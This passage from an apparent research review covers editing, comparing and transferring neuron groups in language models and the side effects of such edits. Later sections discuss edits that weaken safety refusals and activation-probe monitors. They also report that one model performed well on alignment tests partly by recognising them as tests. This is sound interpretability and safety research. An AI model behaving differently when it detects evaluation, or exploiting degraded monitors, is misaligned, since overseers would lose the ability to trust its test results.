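In one of the channels, the activation averages −2.69 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so changing its column adds a nearly constant vector. To test whether this explained the edit's effect, Syed left the weights unedited and added one fixed vector in each of the first three layers. This gave 45.8% accuracy on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the four-column edit, although slightly fewer answers finished. The columns were probably a convenient place to store a constant vector, and nothing suggests that these channels had caused the loops. An editor could store the constant that a permanent mean ablation needs in the same way, provided the layer has a suitable channel.

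Syed's gradient edit and Astra's edit worked in largely separate ways. Syed's made the model stop early, often before it had the right answer. Astra's let the model reason for much longer, but it still ran out of tokens in about a third of cases. Adding a larger gradient edit of 139,750 weights, at half strength, to Astra's edit gave 62.2%, compared with 52.1% for Astra's edit alone under the same grading. The 62.2% is slightly inflated because Syed chose the best of three strengths using the test problems. A weaker version also reached 59.8%.

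### Removing obstacles and adding abilities

Most of these gains come from letting the model use abilities it already had. In Kundu's tests, every MATH-500 answer that the unedited Qwen model finished was correct, and it scored low because 93% of its answers hit the limit. In Syed's tests, the unedited model scored 41.0% with thinking mode off, which avoids the loops. That is close to what the gradient edits achieved with thinking on, and those edits didn't improve the score with thinking off.

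Gemma 3 270M is a useful control because it is a small model that rarely loops. Astra's edits left its MATH-500 score between 7.0% and 7.7%, compared with 6.8% before. Claude's edit moved it from 9.2% to 8.3%, a change within the margin of error. The searches by Hu and colleagues fit this pattern too. The small Qwen model improved by 36.7 points at following instructions but by less than one point on two tests that depend heavily on knowledge, and Astra discarded the edits for those two tests.

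Two other studies show that the pattern isn't a general limit. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, asked language models to turn a set of examples into a weight edit, so that a weaker model could do the task without seeing the examples. Most of the editing models measured how the examples shifted the residual stream at the prompt's last token and wrote that shift into the weights. The sparsest edits used nearly silent feed-forward neurons that respond to the format of the prompt, which is much like adding a neuron. The edits matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on the same examples, including LoRA fine-tuning, but accuracy fell when the wording changed. The edited models could already do the tasks with examples in the prompt, so the edits mostly made an existing ability available without them.

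In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) go further and report installing new capabilities in language, navigation and image recognition from rules or labelled examples. This is possible in principle, since an editor can write any computation that fits into the available weights. But an editor who supplies a rule is building something new rather than finding and changing an existing group of neurons.

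The emotion experiment by Koltcov and colleagues falls in between. Their mathematics model was almost at chance at naming the emotion in a short comment. The agent's edits raised its F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, from 0.10 to about 0.40–0.45 on unseen comments. A simple classifier, written into weights that the agent had picked, reached 0.42. The classifier only read out information from the model's activations, so the information about emotion must already have been there, but the model had not been using it to answer.

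### Groups as the natural unit

These experiments give some evidence that groups are better units to edit than single weights. A gradient method that was free to choose which weights to change put most of its edit into four columns, and training only those columns was enough. In E4B, three chosen neurons did far better than three random ones. Whole columns are also much easier to describe, test and reverse than 1,398 scattered weights.

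These results give much less support to the idea that a behaviour belongs to one particular group. Editing neurons in the middle layers, a neuron in the last layer, attention channels near the input or a handful of token vectors could stop the same loops. The choice of weights also made little difference once Syed trained enough of them. With 139,750 trainable weights, about as many as in Astra's edit, choosing them at random gave 43.4%, nearly the same as choosing them by gradient. Location matters most when an edit is very small, or when the editor calculates the new values instead of training them.

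Different large groups of neurons can also be deleted with little loss, so a group can be dispensable without being a meaningful unit. Koltcov and colleagues asked their agent to remove as many neurons as possible from the mathematics model without lowering its notation score by more than 0.01. One run removed 15% of the neurons, mostly in the later layers, and another removed 12.5%, mostly in the first few. The two sets shared only 86 neurons, whereas random sets of those sizes would share about 4,700. Both edited models still solved 84–86% of the practice second-order equations, compared with 88% before.

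The coalition method forms groups by looking for neurons that depend on one another, which none of these studies did. The 1,062 neurons in Gemma 4 31B and the weights in Syed's edit were selected by individual scores. A direct test would apply the same operation, at several strengths, to a coalition, the same number of individually top-ranked neurons and a matched random set, then compare the results on held-out prompts. If the coalition did no better than the individually ranked neurons, measuring synergy would not help in choosing which neurons to edit.

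## Comparing models and moving groups between them

Besides editing, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed comparing models by their groups and transferring groups from one model to another. Both require deciding which neurons in model B correspond to a group in model A. This is easy for a model and its fine-tuned version, because neuron 3513 of a layer in one corresponds to neuron 3513 of the same layer in the other. In separately trained models, sharing a number doesn't indicate that two neurons correspond.

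### Why neuron numbers don't carry over

Take a feed-forward layer with two neurons. On some input, neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and the output column (1, 0), and neuron 2 has an activation of 3 and the column (0, 1). The layer outputs

$$2\,(1, 0) + 3\,(0, 1) = (2, 3).$$

Swapping the two neurons, with each one's rows in the up and gate projections moved along with its column, changes only the order in which the layer adds the two terms, so its output is the same for every input. But if someone copied neuron 1 of the original version over neuron 1 of the swapped version, the swapped version would contain the same neuron twice and output (4, 0) for this input.

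Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, write such a reordering with a permutation matrix $P$. For a gated layer, it becomes

$$W_{\text{up}}' = P\,W_{\text{up}}, \qquad W_{\text{gate}}' = P\,W_{\text{gate}}, \qquad W_{\text{down}}' = W_{\text{down}}\,P^{\top}.$$

The number of possible orderings of 14,336 neurons has more than 53,000 digits, and training from a random start puts them in an arbitrary order. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and usually changes each neuron only a little, so the neurons keep their numbering. Two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor therefore also share a numbering.

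In gated layers, doubling a neuron's up weights and halving its column leaves its contribution unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both. Two neurons can therefore make the same contribution with activations of opposite sign, so anyone matching neurons between models with gated layers, such as Llama, should ignore the sign of the correlation between their activations.

### A model and its fine-tuned version

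When the numbering is shared, an analyst can take three measurements for each group: how far its weights moved, how much its activations changed on the same text, and how much ablating it harms a behaviour in each model. The measurements can disagree, and the pattern of disagreement helps explain what fine-tuning did.

| Weights | Activations | Ablation effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
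| Changed | Changed | Changed | Fine-tuning altered the group itself |
| Same | Changed | Changed | Earlier layers now give the group different input |
| Same | Same | Changed | Later layers use the group's output differently, or its backups have changed |
| Changed | Same | Same | The weight changes don't matter on the text tested |

Published comparisons mostly cover single neurons, and their results seem to conflict. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) assigned each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B the token that its up weights match best. In the Instruct version, 75.4% of neurons kept the same token. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks in two small models. The lists for the base and instruction-tuned versions shared only 17 to 58 neurons (8–29%), although both lists were concentrated in the same layers. The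 paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons.

Both results can be right, because a neuron can keep its meaning and still drop out of the top 200. But "replaces" is probably too strong. Rankings can be unstable even within one model, as the single-answer rankings for Gemma 4's repetition loops showed, so the comparison needs a baseline. An analyst should select the group twice in the base model, using different prompts, and count how many neurons change. The analyst should then attribute only changes beyond that number to fine-tuning.

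The choice of text also matters, because comparing groups only on web text could miss most of what instruction tuning changed. According to *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B have similar activations at corresponding depths on web text, but their later layers diverge on instructions. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) found that fine-tuning LLaMA 2 7B added instruction-specific neurons mainly in the early and late layers.

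A more direct approach is to choose a group of neurons in one model and test the same neurons in the other. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *H-Neurons* with neurons that predict hallucinations (plausible but false answers). They trained a classifier to use as few neurons as possible. In Llama 3.1 8B, it used roughly ten and classified answers to trivia questions correctly 70% of the time, compared with 56% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. Amplifying such neurons generally made the tuned models more likely to accept false premises and to give in when a user challenged a correct answer.

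The neurons that Gao and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models also predicted hallucinations in the corresponding base models, so the signal existed before instruction tuning. Testing whether the group also had the same influence on behaviour would require amplifying it in the base models too.

### Finding partners in unrelated models

When two models don't share neuron numbering, the usual approach is to run both on the same text and look for neurons active on the same tokens. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) used an early version of this, ranking each neuron by its best correlation with any neuron in another model trained for the same task. However, when a neuron is compared with thousands of others, its best correlation can be fairly high by chance.

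*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) subtracts a baseline to correct for this. For neuron $i$, the excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \operatorname{mean}_m\Big[\max_{j}\,\rho(i, j_m) - \max_{j}\,\rho(i, \tilde{j}_m)\Big].$$

Here $j_m$ is a neuron in another model $m$, and $\tilde{j}_m$ is a channel of the same layer after a random rotation, which mixes the neurons together. If a neuron's best correlations average 0.75 with real neurons and 0.20 with rotated channels, its excess correlation is 0.55. When one GPT-2 Medium model was compared with four other GPT-2 Medium models, only 1,253 of its 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5.

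Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar test to five smaller GPT-2 models, but compared each neuron with one other model at a time. Late in training, 5.7% of neurons passed the 0.5 threshold, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6, so the number of "universal" neurons depends heavily on the cutoff. Within each study, the models had the same architecture, which should make matching neurons easier to find than between, say, Llama and Qwen.

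Matching neurons one by one is therefore a poor way to match groups. The coalitions in the ranking experiments averaged about 28 neurons. If 1.3–5.7% of neurons have a match in another model, a group of that size would contain 0.4 to 1.6 matched neurons, unless universal neurons cluster in the same groups. Nandan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied individual neurons, not families of them.

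They did find that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing the others, especially in the first layer, so the few neurons with partners may be unusually important. But Nandan and colleagues report that the comparison zeroed all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, with minimal effect. That is hard to believe for a working language model, so the comparison may have used a smaller sample.

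Another drawback of choosing the best partner for each neuron separately is that several neurons can end up with the same partner. Suppose neuron A1 has a correlation of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. B1 is the best partner for both. An assignment algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.00 for pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2.

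Rinaldi and colleagues apply assignment directly to the weights, so their method needs no text. Reordering one layer changes how the next layer's weights line up, and finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable. They therefore solve one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeat until the result stops changing. An assignment gives every neuron a partner even when the match is poor, so the analyst still needs a minimum score or a control such as the rotated layer.

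Two groups can also correspond when their individual neurons don't. Suppose two neurons in model A have independent activations $x$ and $y$ with equal variance, and two neurons in model B have activations $x + y$ and $x - y$. Each neuron in A has a correlation of about 0.71 in absolute value with each neuron in B, so no one-to-one matching is right, yet the two groups carry exactly the same information. A regression that predicts one group's activations from the other's would detect this. The analyst should run it in both directions and compare the fit with that of random groups of the same size. Ablating each group on the same prompts would show whether the two models use the information in the same way.

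### Comparing learned features

Crosscoders avoid matching neurons altogether. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one list of features for both. On a given text, feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ but a separate direction in each model:

$$h^A \approx \sum_j f_j\,d_j^A, \qquad h^B \approx \sum_j f_j\,d_j^B.$$

If a feature's direction in model B has a length close to zero, the feature appears to exist only in model A.

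That inference can be wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the standard training method penalizes the lengths of the directions, so it can shrink a weak but real direction to zero. It can also represent one shared concept with different features in the two models. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, and most of them had one of these problems. Keeping only the most active features in each batch, without a penalty on length, largely solved both problems.

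Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B on 100 million pairs of activations and reserved some features for each model alone. These included a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Amplifying either feature moved its model's answers in the expected direction.

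The share of reserved features is a design choice, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. In a simulation with known answers, reserving features helped the crosscoder find more of the truly exclusive concepts but generally also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore ran a separate check on the real models. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature, and tested whether the translated feature had a similar effect.

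The shared features are more useful for finding corresponding groups. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) in Llama without using the crosscoder, then rebuilt it from shared features. When they added the Qwen version of this direction to Qwen, the model became sycophantic in much the same way. An analyst could also use attribution to rank the neurons in each model by how much they contribute to one shared feature, and treat the top neurons in each model as corresponding groups. This would replace a difficult matching problem with an ordinary search in each model, although any mistakes in the crosscoder would carry over to the groups.

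### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Subtracting one model's activations from another's is sometimes enough to show what fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as treating false claims about baking as true or giving risky financial advice. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averages the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions.

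The averages pointed to the training subject even though the texts were unrelated to it. For one of the baking models, the difference translated into tokens such as *culinary*. An AI agent with access to these readings identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. The trace probably comes from overfitting to something all the training examples share, so models with broader training may be harder to read than these.

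This concern also applies to coalitions, because Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on a single narrow task. If fine-tuning shifts activations on nearly all text, many groups will look different from those in the base model even if they do nothing specific to ranking. An analyst could first subtract each neuron's average shift on unrelated text, then compare what remains.

### What a copied neuron needs

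A neuron reads and writes particular directions in the residual stream, and the same direction can represent different concepts in different models. Suppose model A stores "plural" in the first entry of the stream and "past tense" in the second, and model B does the reverse. A neuron that reads and writes "plural" in A would read and write "past tense" if copied into B. In practice, each concept is spread over thousands of entries, and two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so a copied neuron would mostly respond to noise.

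Models with a common ancestor largely share these directions. For separately trained models, finding the right order of neurons and entries helps only a little. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues took the weight changes from fine-tuning one image model and added them to another with the same architecture but different pretraining. Accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell by 22.0 percentage points without reordering but rose by 3.6 points, from 46.0% to 49.6%, with it. The largest gain across four image tasks was 5.0 points. The original fine-tuned model scored above 95% on both that task and the house-number task, so reordering recovered roughly a tenth of the possible gain at best.

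*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses the receiving model's gradients to filter the weight changes, without first aligning the two models.

A learned translation can rotate directions as well as reorder entries. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, run both base models on the same inputs and collect their activations in matrices $S$ and $T$, with one row per token. They then find

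$$Q = \arg\min_Q \lVert SQ - T \rVert^2,$$

where $Q$ may rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. For models of equal width, someone could translate a neuron by multiplying its up row, gate row and column (written as a row) by $Q$. Rotating an activation and a weight vector together leaves their product unchanged, so the neuron would fire in B as it did in A, provided that B's residual stream really is close to a rotated copy of A's.

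The method uses the map $Q$ to move the effects of fine-tuning, rather than neurons, between models. It records how fine-tuning changed the output of each block in the first model, translates that change with $Q$, and calculates an update to the down projection of a block at similar depth in the second model. In a transfer from a smaller image model to a larger one, this raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 73.9% to 84.4%, about half the gain from fine-tuning the larger model directly. With a random map in place of $Q$, accuracy stayed at 73.9%, so the gain depended on $Q$. Unlike reordering, the method needs sample inputs from the task.

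The results for language models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, varied by skill.

| Skill and direction | Receiving model before | After transfer | Fine-tuned source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 0.5B → 1.5B | 25.4 | 43.5 | 31.9 |
| Following instructions, 1.5B → 0.5B | 19.5 | 30.6 | 43.8 |
| School mathematics, 1.5B → 3B | 73.9 | 75.1 | 76.3 |
| School mathematics, 1.5B → 0.5B | 33.2 | 34.2 | 76.3 |

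The larger model ended up better at following instructions than the model that supplied the change, so it must have combined the change with its own abilities. Mathematical performance barely improved, possibly because following instructions depends largely on using existing abilities in the right way, while the small model lacks the mathematical ability that the change was supposed to bring out. These updates also alter whole down projections, so they don't show that moving a small group of neurons could transfer the skill.

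### Moving weights between related models

Transplanting a small part of a model goes back at least to 2023, when Panigrahi and colleagues used skill grafting. They copied selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the pretrained model and found that about 0.01% of the weights recovered most of the fine-tuned performance.

The closest recent work is by Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CNT*, short for cross-model neuron transfer. Despite the name, the method copies individually selected weights, not whole neurons. It moves from the recipient's weights to the donor's in small steps and scores weight $i$ by

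$$\text{Score}_i = (r_i - d_i)\,\operatorname{mean}_k\,[s_{i,k}].$$

Here $r_i$ and $d_i$ are the weight's values in the recipient and the donor, and $s_{i,k}$ is the slope of a loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to that weight at step $k$. When the goal is to add a skill, $\mathcal{L}$ is lower if the model behaves like the donor on prompts that need the skill and like the recipient on similar prompts that don't. The method copies the weights with the highest scores.

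Zhao and colleagues used it to improve how two models handled a mixture of harmful and benign requests, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the donor. In one recipient, Hermes 2 Pro, copying 0.023% of the weights raised the share of requests handled correctly by 44.7 percentage points, compared with 34.3 for LoRA fine-tuning. In the other, copying 0.012% raised it by 37.0 points, compared with 33.5 for LoRA. General knowledge scores didn't fall. The 0.023% is about 1.8 million weights, as many as 150 neurons contain, but they were scattered across the model.

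In another test, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer stereotyped sentences, then copied selected weights back from the original model. A stereotype score, where 50 is ideal, fell from 77.5 to 64.7, close to the original's 65.7. Copying the same number of random weights lowered it only to 77.1, and choosing weights by gradient size lowered it to 75.5. This is good evidence that the selection method works, but the donor was an earlier version of the recipient, so the transfer only restored some of its old weights.

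The safety transfers had a similar advantage, because both recipients and the donor descend from Llama 3 8B. Zhao and colleagues measured compatibility by replacing a random 10% of a model's weights with a donor's and checking how much its predictions changed. The average change was 0.013 between Llama 3 8B and its descendants, and 0.039 when the donor was Llama 3.1 8B. In one comparison, the less compatible donor made the transfer less effective and lowered the recipient's score on a general knowledge test by over two points. The method can't help when the neurons are in a different order, and it doesn't test whether the selected weights form groups.

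Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, avoid selection entirely. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtract:

$$w = \theta^{+} - \theta^{-}, \qquad \theta' = \theta + k\,w.$$

The factor $k$ sets the strength and direction of the edit. If one weight rises by 0.05 in the first copy and by 0.03 in the second, $w$ contains the difference, 0.02. Changes that both copies share, such as adjusting to the format of the training examples, cancel out.

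Their method works on the original model and on models fine-tuned from it. On sycophancy tests unlike the training data, it generally worked better than adding a direction to the activations, particularly for changing the model's answers and not just its tone. They checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

This is a strong alternative to moving groups because it needs no neuron search and captures changes anywhere in the model, but the editor doesn't know what the difference contains. An editor could combine the two approaches by adding $w$ only to the weights of a chosen group. If changing a small group produced most of the effect, that change would be easier to inspect and reverse than the full difference.

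### Combining circuits into larger skills

If groups were modular, an editor could also combine several simple ones into a more complex skill. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested this idea in a transformer with 58 million parameters they had trained to edit strings. For each of ten operations, they found a circuit of attention and feed-forward activations that could do the task when they replaced all other activations with averages. They then kept two circuits active at once.

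Combining circuits worked best on *echo*, which copies a string and repeats its last symbol. Neither the circuit for repeating a whole string nor the one for reversing it could do this alone, but together they got 78% of cases right. Other combinations were weaker. The combined *swap* and *reverse* circuits solved 33% of *shift* tasks and 45% of *reverse* tasks, compared with 96% of *reverse* tasks for the *reverse* circuit alone.

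The full model could already do *echo* in over 95% of cases, which makes the *echo* result less impressive. Any combination contains more of the model than either circuit alone, so it may have restored enough of what the model already used for *echo*. Adding the same number of random units to one circuit would test this. The circuits weren't small either, since the largest contained 39% of the activations.

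Combining whole weight changes also causes interference. When Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues transferred the changes for eight image tasks to the larger model separately, average accuracy rose by 10.7 points. Adding all eight changes before the transfer reduced the gain to 1.8 points, and a more careful merging method gave 5.2. Deng and colleagues' concept and relation modules are still the better evidence for composition, but they steered the model while it ran and didn't change its weights.

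### A test of moving coalitions

No published experiment appears to have moved a coalition from one model to another. A first step would be to copy a coalition's fine-tuned weights into the base model, to test whether the coalition is enough to produce a skill. This would be fairly easy, because it reverses the ablation that Chowdhury and colleagues used to test whether a skill depends on a coalition.

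A researcher could copy increasing numbers of coalitions into the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and measure how much of the ranking improvement from fine-tuning this recovers on new queries. They could then compare the result with four alternatives.

| What the researcher copies | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The same number of neurons with the highest individual scores | Whether choosing neurons as a group helps |
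| Random neurons in the same layers whose weights changed as much | Whether any large changes would do |
| The same number of weights selected by CNT | Whether whole neurons are a good unit |
| The entire fine-tuning change | How much there is to recover |

Repeating this with a chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B as the recipient would show whether a coalition still works when the rest of the network has changed.

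The harder step is moving a group to an unrelated recipient model such as Mistral 7B, whose layers have the same dimensions. The researcher would learn $Q$ from the two base models, using positions where their tokens end at the same place in the text, then use it to translate each neuron's rows and column. The rows would also need adjusting for the rescaling step before each layer. Coalitions rarely persisted even from one layer to the next, so trying several nearby layers in the recipient would be sensible.

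A translated neuron would bring its original job with it as well as the ranking skill. To move only what fine-tuning added, the researcher could insert two neurons for each member of the coalition, one with the fine-tuned weights and one with the old weights and a reversed column. Together they contribute

$$g_i\,w_i - g_i^0\,w_i^0,$$

which is exactly the change that fine-tuning made to that neuron's output. An average coalition would then need about 56 new neurons.

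The controls would be the same coalition without translation, the same coalition with a random rotation, and the individually top-ranked neurons translated with the same $Q$. Coalitions would be the better unit for transfer only if they outperformed the translated top-ranked neurons on new queries without damaging other abilities more. If both groups of neurons failed but a full update like that of Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues succeeded, the skill would probably be too spread out to move in small groups.

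## Side effects of editing partly understood groups

Deleting a group of neurons removes all of its functions, but an editor usually knows only some of them. An edit can therefore fix the targeted fault and still damage other behavior that the editor didn't check.

### Groups with more than one function

The most direct side effect is damage to other abilities that use the same neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, measured it by trying to delete programming ability from several language models. With $g_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, they scored each feed-forward neuron by

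$$\text{Score}(i) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{code}}|g_i|}{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{general}}|g_i| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted 2% of the neurons at a time, starting with the highest scores, and recalculated the scores after each step in case other neurons had taken over.

In OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, cutting next-token accuracy on code by about 35% also lowered accuracy on general text by about 5%. Cutting code accuracy by about 80% lowered accuracy on general text by about 20%. Beyond the first 35 points, each point cut from code accuracy lowered general accuracy by more than twice as much as before, on average. This is what one would expect if the method first deletes neurons that mainly serve code and then has to delete neurons with more general functions.

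Closely related abilities were harder to separate. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping general text. Anyone editing a model should therefore test the abilities most closely related to the target most carefully, such as other programming languages after an edit to Python.

A newer method tries to exclude shared neurons before the edit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, score a neuron by how much its contribution $g_i w_i$ points in the same direction as the layer's total output $m$:

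$$e_i = g_i\,\frac{w_i \cdot m}{\lVert m \rVert}.$$

If the layer outputs (3, 4), a neuron that contributes (2, 1) scores 2 and one that contributes (1, 3) scores 3. The neurons' scores add up to 5, the length of the output. The method favours neurons whose scores are high and steady across many examples of the target ability. It then skips any neuron that also ranks highly on a reference set of other text.

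Wang and colleagues report that suppressing neurons from their rankings had more specific effects than suppressing neurons chosen using gradients. But the filter protects only abilities that the reference set covers. It also can't help if the target ability depends mostly on shared neurons.

Safety and general ability share some neurons. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) compared the top 5% of neurons for each in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two unrelated lists of this size would have an index of about 0.026. The overlap was large in some layers, but it was smaller in feed-forward layers than in attention layers.

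Choosing neurons more carefully may not prevent side effects. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) examined neurons that matter for both safety and helpfulness, in models trained to favour one or the other. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpful model into the safe one raised helpfulness scores by 2.1 to 9.3 points, but also raised harm scores by 2.8 to 9.7 points. Copying in the other direction lowered both scores. Safety and helpfulness need different activations from the same neurons, so deleting or rescaling those neurons will affect both.

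### Edits that interact

Two edits can each pass every test alone and still do harm when combined. Suppose a model closes its brackets whenever the total push towards a closing bracket exceeds 2, and groups A and B each supply 3. One editor deletes A to fix an unrelated fault, and another deletes B from the original model. Each edited model still has a push of 3, which is enough. If the developer ships both edits together, the push falls to 0 and the model leaves its brackets open.

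Edits in different layers can also interact because an edit in an earlier layer changes the input to later ones. Suppose an editor doubles the output column of a neuron whose gate value is normally 2. If an edit in an earlier layer lowers the gate value to −1, the neuron's SiLU output falls from 1.76 to −0.27, so the later edit now doubles a small contribution of the opposite sign.

There is little direct evidence on how pairs of neuron-group edits combine. Larger changes have combined well in some cases and badly in others. Adding Syed's gradient edit to Astra's neuron edit improved on the neuron edit alone, but when Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues combined the eight image tasks they had transferred, most of the gains were lost.

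*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that compression and fine-tuning may interact in their effects on safety monitors, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Compressing the model by storing its weights with fewer bits seriously damaged only 1.5% of the monitors. LoRA fine-tuning damaged 43%, and LoRA fine-tuning of a compressed model damaged 54%. But the 43% is an average over three training datasets, while the 54% comes from only one of them, so some of the difference may come from the data.

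An editor can measure the interaction between two edits by testing four versions of the model and combining their scores as in the coalition method's pair score. If the model scores 80 originally, 79 with either edit alone and 70 with both, the interaction is 70 − 79 − 79 + 80 = −8 points.

Ten edits form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so testing them all is rarely practical. It makes more sense to test the exact combination that will ship and to repeat every earlier test whenever someone adds an edit. When people edit facts in a model, for example, the damage can build up over many edits. If each edit has its own switch, the team can also find out which edits caused a test to fail.

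### Inputs nobody tested

Test prompts cover a tiny part of what people ask a model to do. If an edit makes a model fail on one request in 1,000, a test with 500 random requests has a 61% chance of finding no failures. When a test of n random requests finds none, it shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 500 requests that limit is 0.6%, or 6,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day.

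Choosing neurons by their average activity makes rare failures more likely. A neuron with an activation of 5 on one token in 1,000 and zero elsewhere averages only 0.005. It would count as almost irrelevant to general text under the score that Pochinkov and Schoots used, even if it is essential where it fires.

An editor can search for side effects without knowing in advance what they are. The editor first runs the original model on a large body of text and ranks the passages by the length of the vector that deleting the group would remove, $\sum_{i \in S} g_i w_i$. The editor then reads the top-ranked passages and turns them into tests, because the edit can have little direct effect where this vector is close to zero.

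This search can miss a small effect that adds up over hundreds of tokens, as in the repetition loops of Gemma 4. It also misses anything the text collection doesn't contain. Comparing complete answers from the original and edited models, including very long ones, catches some of what the search misses.

An edit could also change how a model behaves when it recognizes a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, did well on alignment tests partly because it could tell that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. If a neuron edit accidentally strengthened the same signal, the model's test scores would improve even if its behaviour in real use didn't.

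Fixed tests are therefore not enough for an edited model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines them with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers look for bad behaviour.

### Safeguards that weaken by accident

Models learn safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, in the same weights as everything else. Editing a group of neurons to fix formatting or repetition can therefore accidentally weaken a safeguard, and the usual tests of general ability may not detect this.

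In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), silencing neurons associated with safety made a Qwen model much less safe, but it affected general ability about as little as silencing random neurons in the same layers. A good score in mathematics or general knowledge is therefore no evidence that safeguards are intact. These neurons look more specialized than the overlap in Llama 2 would suggest, possibly because the studies used different models and selection methods.

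Findings about one kind of refusal also don't always apply to others. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) examined a small Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests in general and of requests related to suicide. The two kinds of refusal mostly depended on the same neurons, but the most important neuron for the first wasn't among the top 500 for the second. Ablating the general safety neurons changed the wording of the model's answers without producing harmful content, and it made the refusal about suicide firmer.

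An editor should run the same safety tests before and after every edit, whatever its purpose, and report the results for each category separately. The tests should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses more of both hasn't become better at telling them apart. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, since a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in how often the model refuses.

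### Monitors built for the old model

Many developers use probes as monitors. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the activations at one layer to score each prompt, for example for harmfulness, and the system flags prompts whose scores reach a threshold. An edit can change the activations while the probe and its threshold stay the same.

For a probe that reads the residual stream immediately after the edited layer, an editor can calculate the effect exactly. If $p$ is the probe's weight vector, deleting a group $S$ changes the score by

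$$-\sum_{i \in S} g_i\,(p \cdot w_i).$$

If a neuron's activation is 2 and its column $w_i$ gives $p \cdot w_i = 0.3$, the neuron contributes 0.6 to the probe's score, and deleting it removes that contribution. The scores of probes at later layers also depend on how the layers in between respond to the deletion. A probe at a layer before the edit gives prompts the same scores as before.

Duan tested four kinds of probe on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Duan counted an AUC loss of at least 0.05 as serious. Probes for private information had serious losses in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from harmless ones. In a smaller check, newly trained probes recovered a median of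 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still present in a different form.

Other probes have held up much better. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harmfulness probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. Part of the difference may be because Tsatsos chose the layers where harmfulness was easiest to read, while Duan used six fixed depths.

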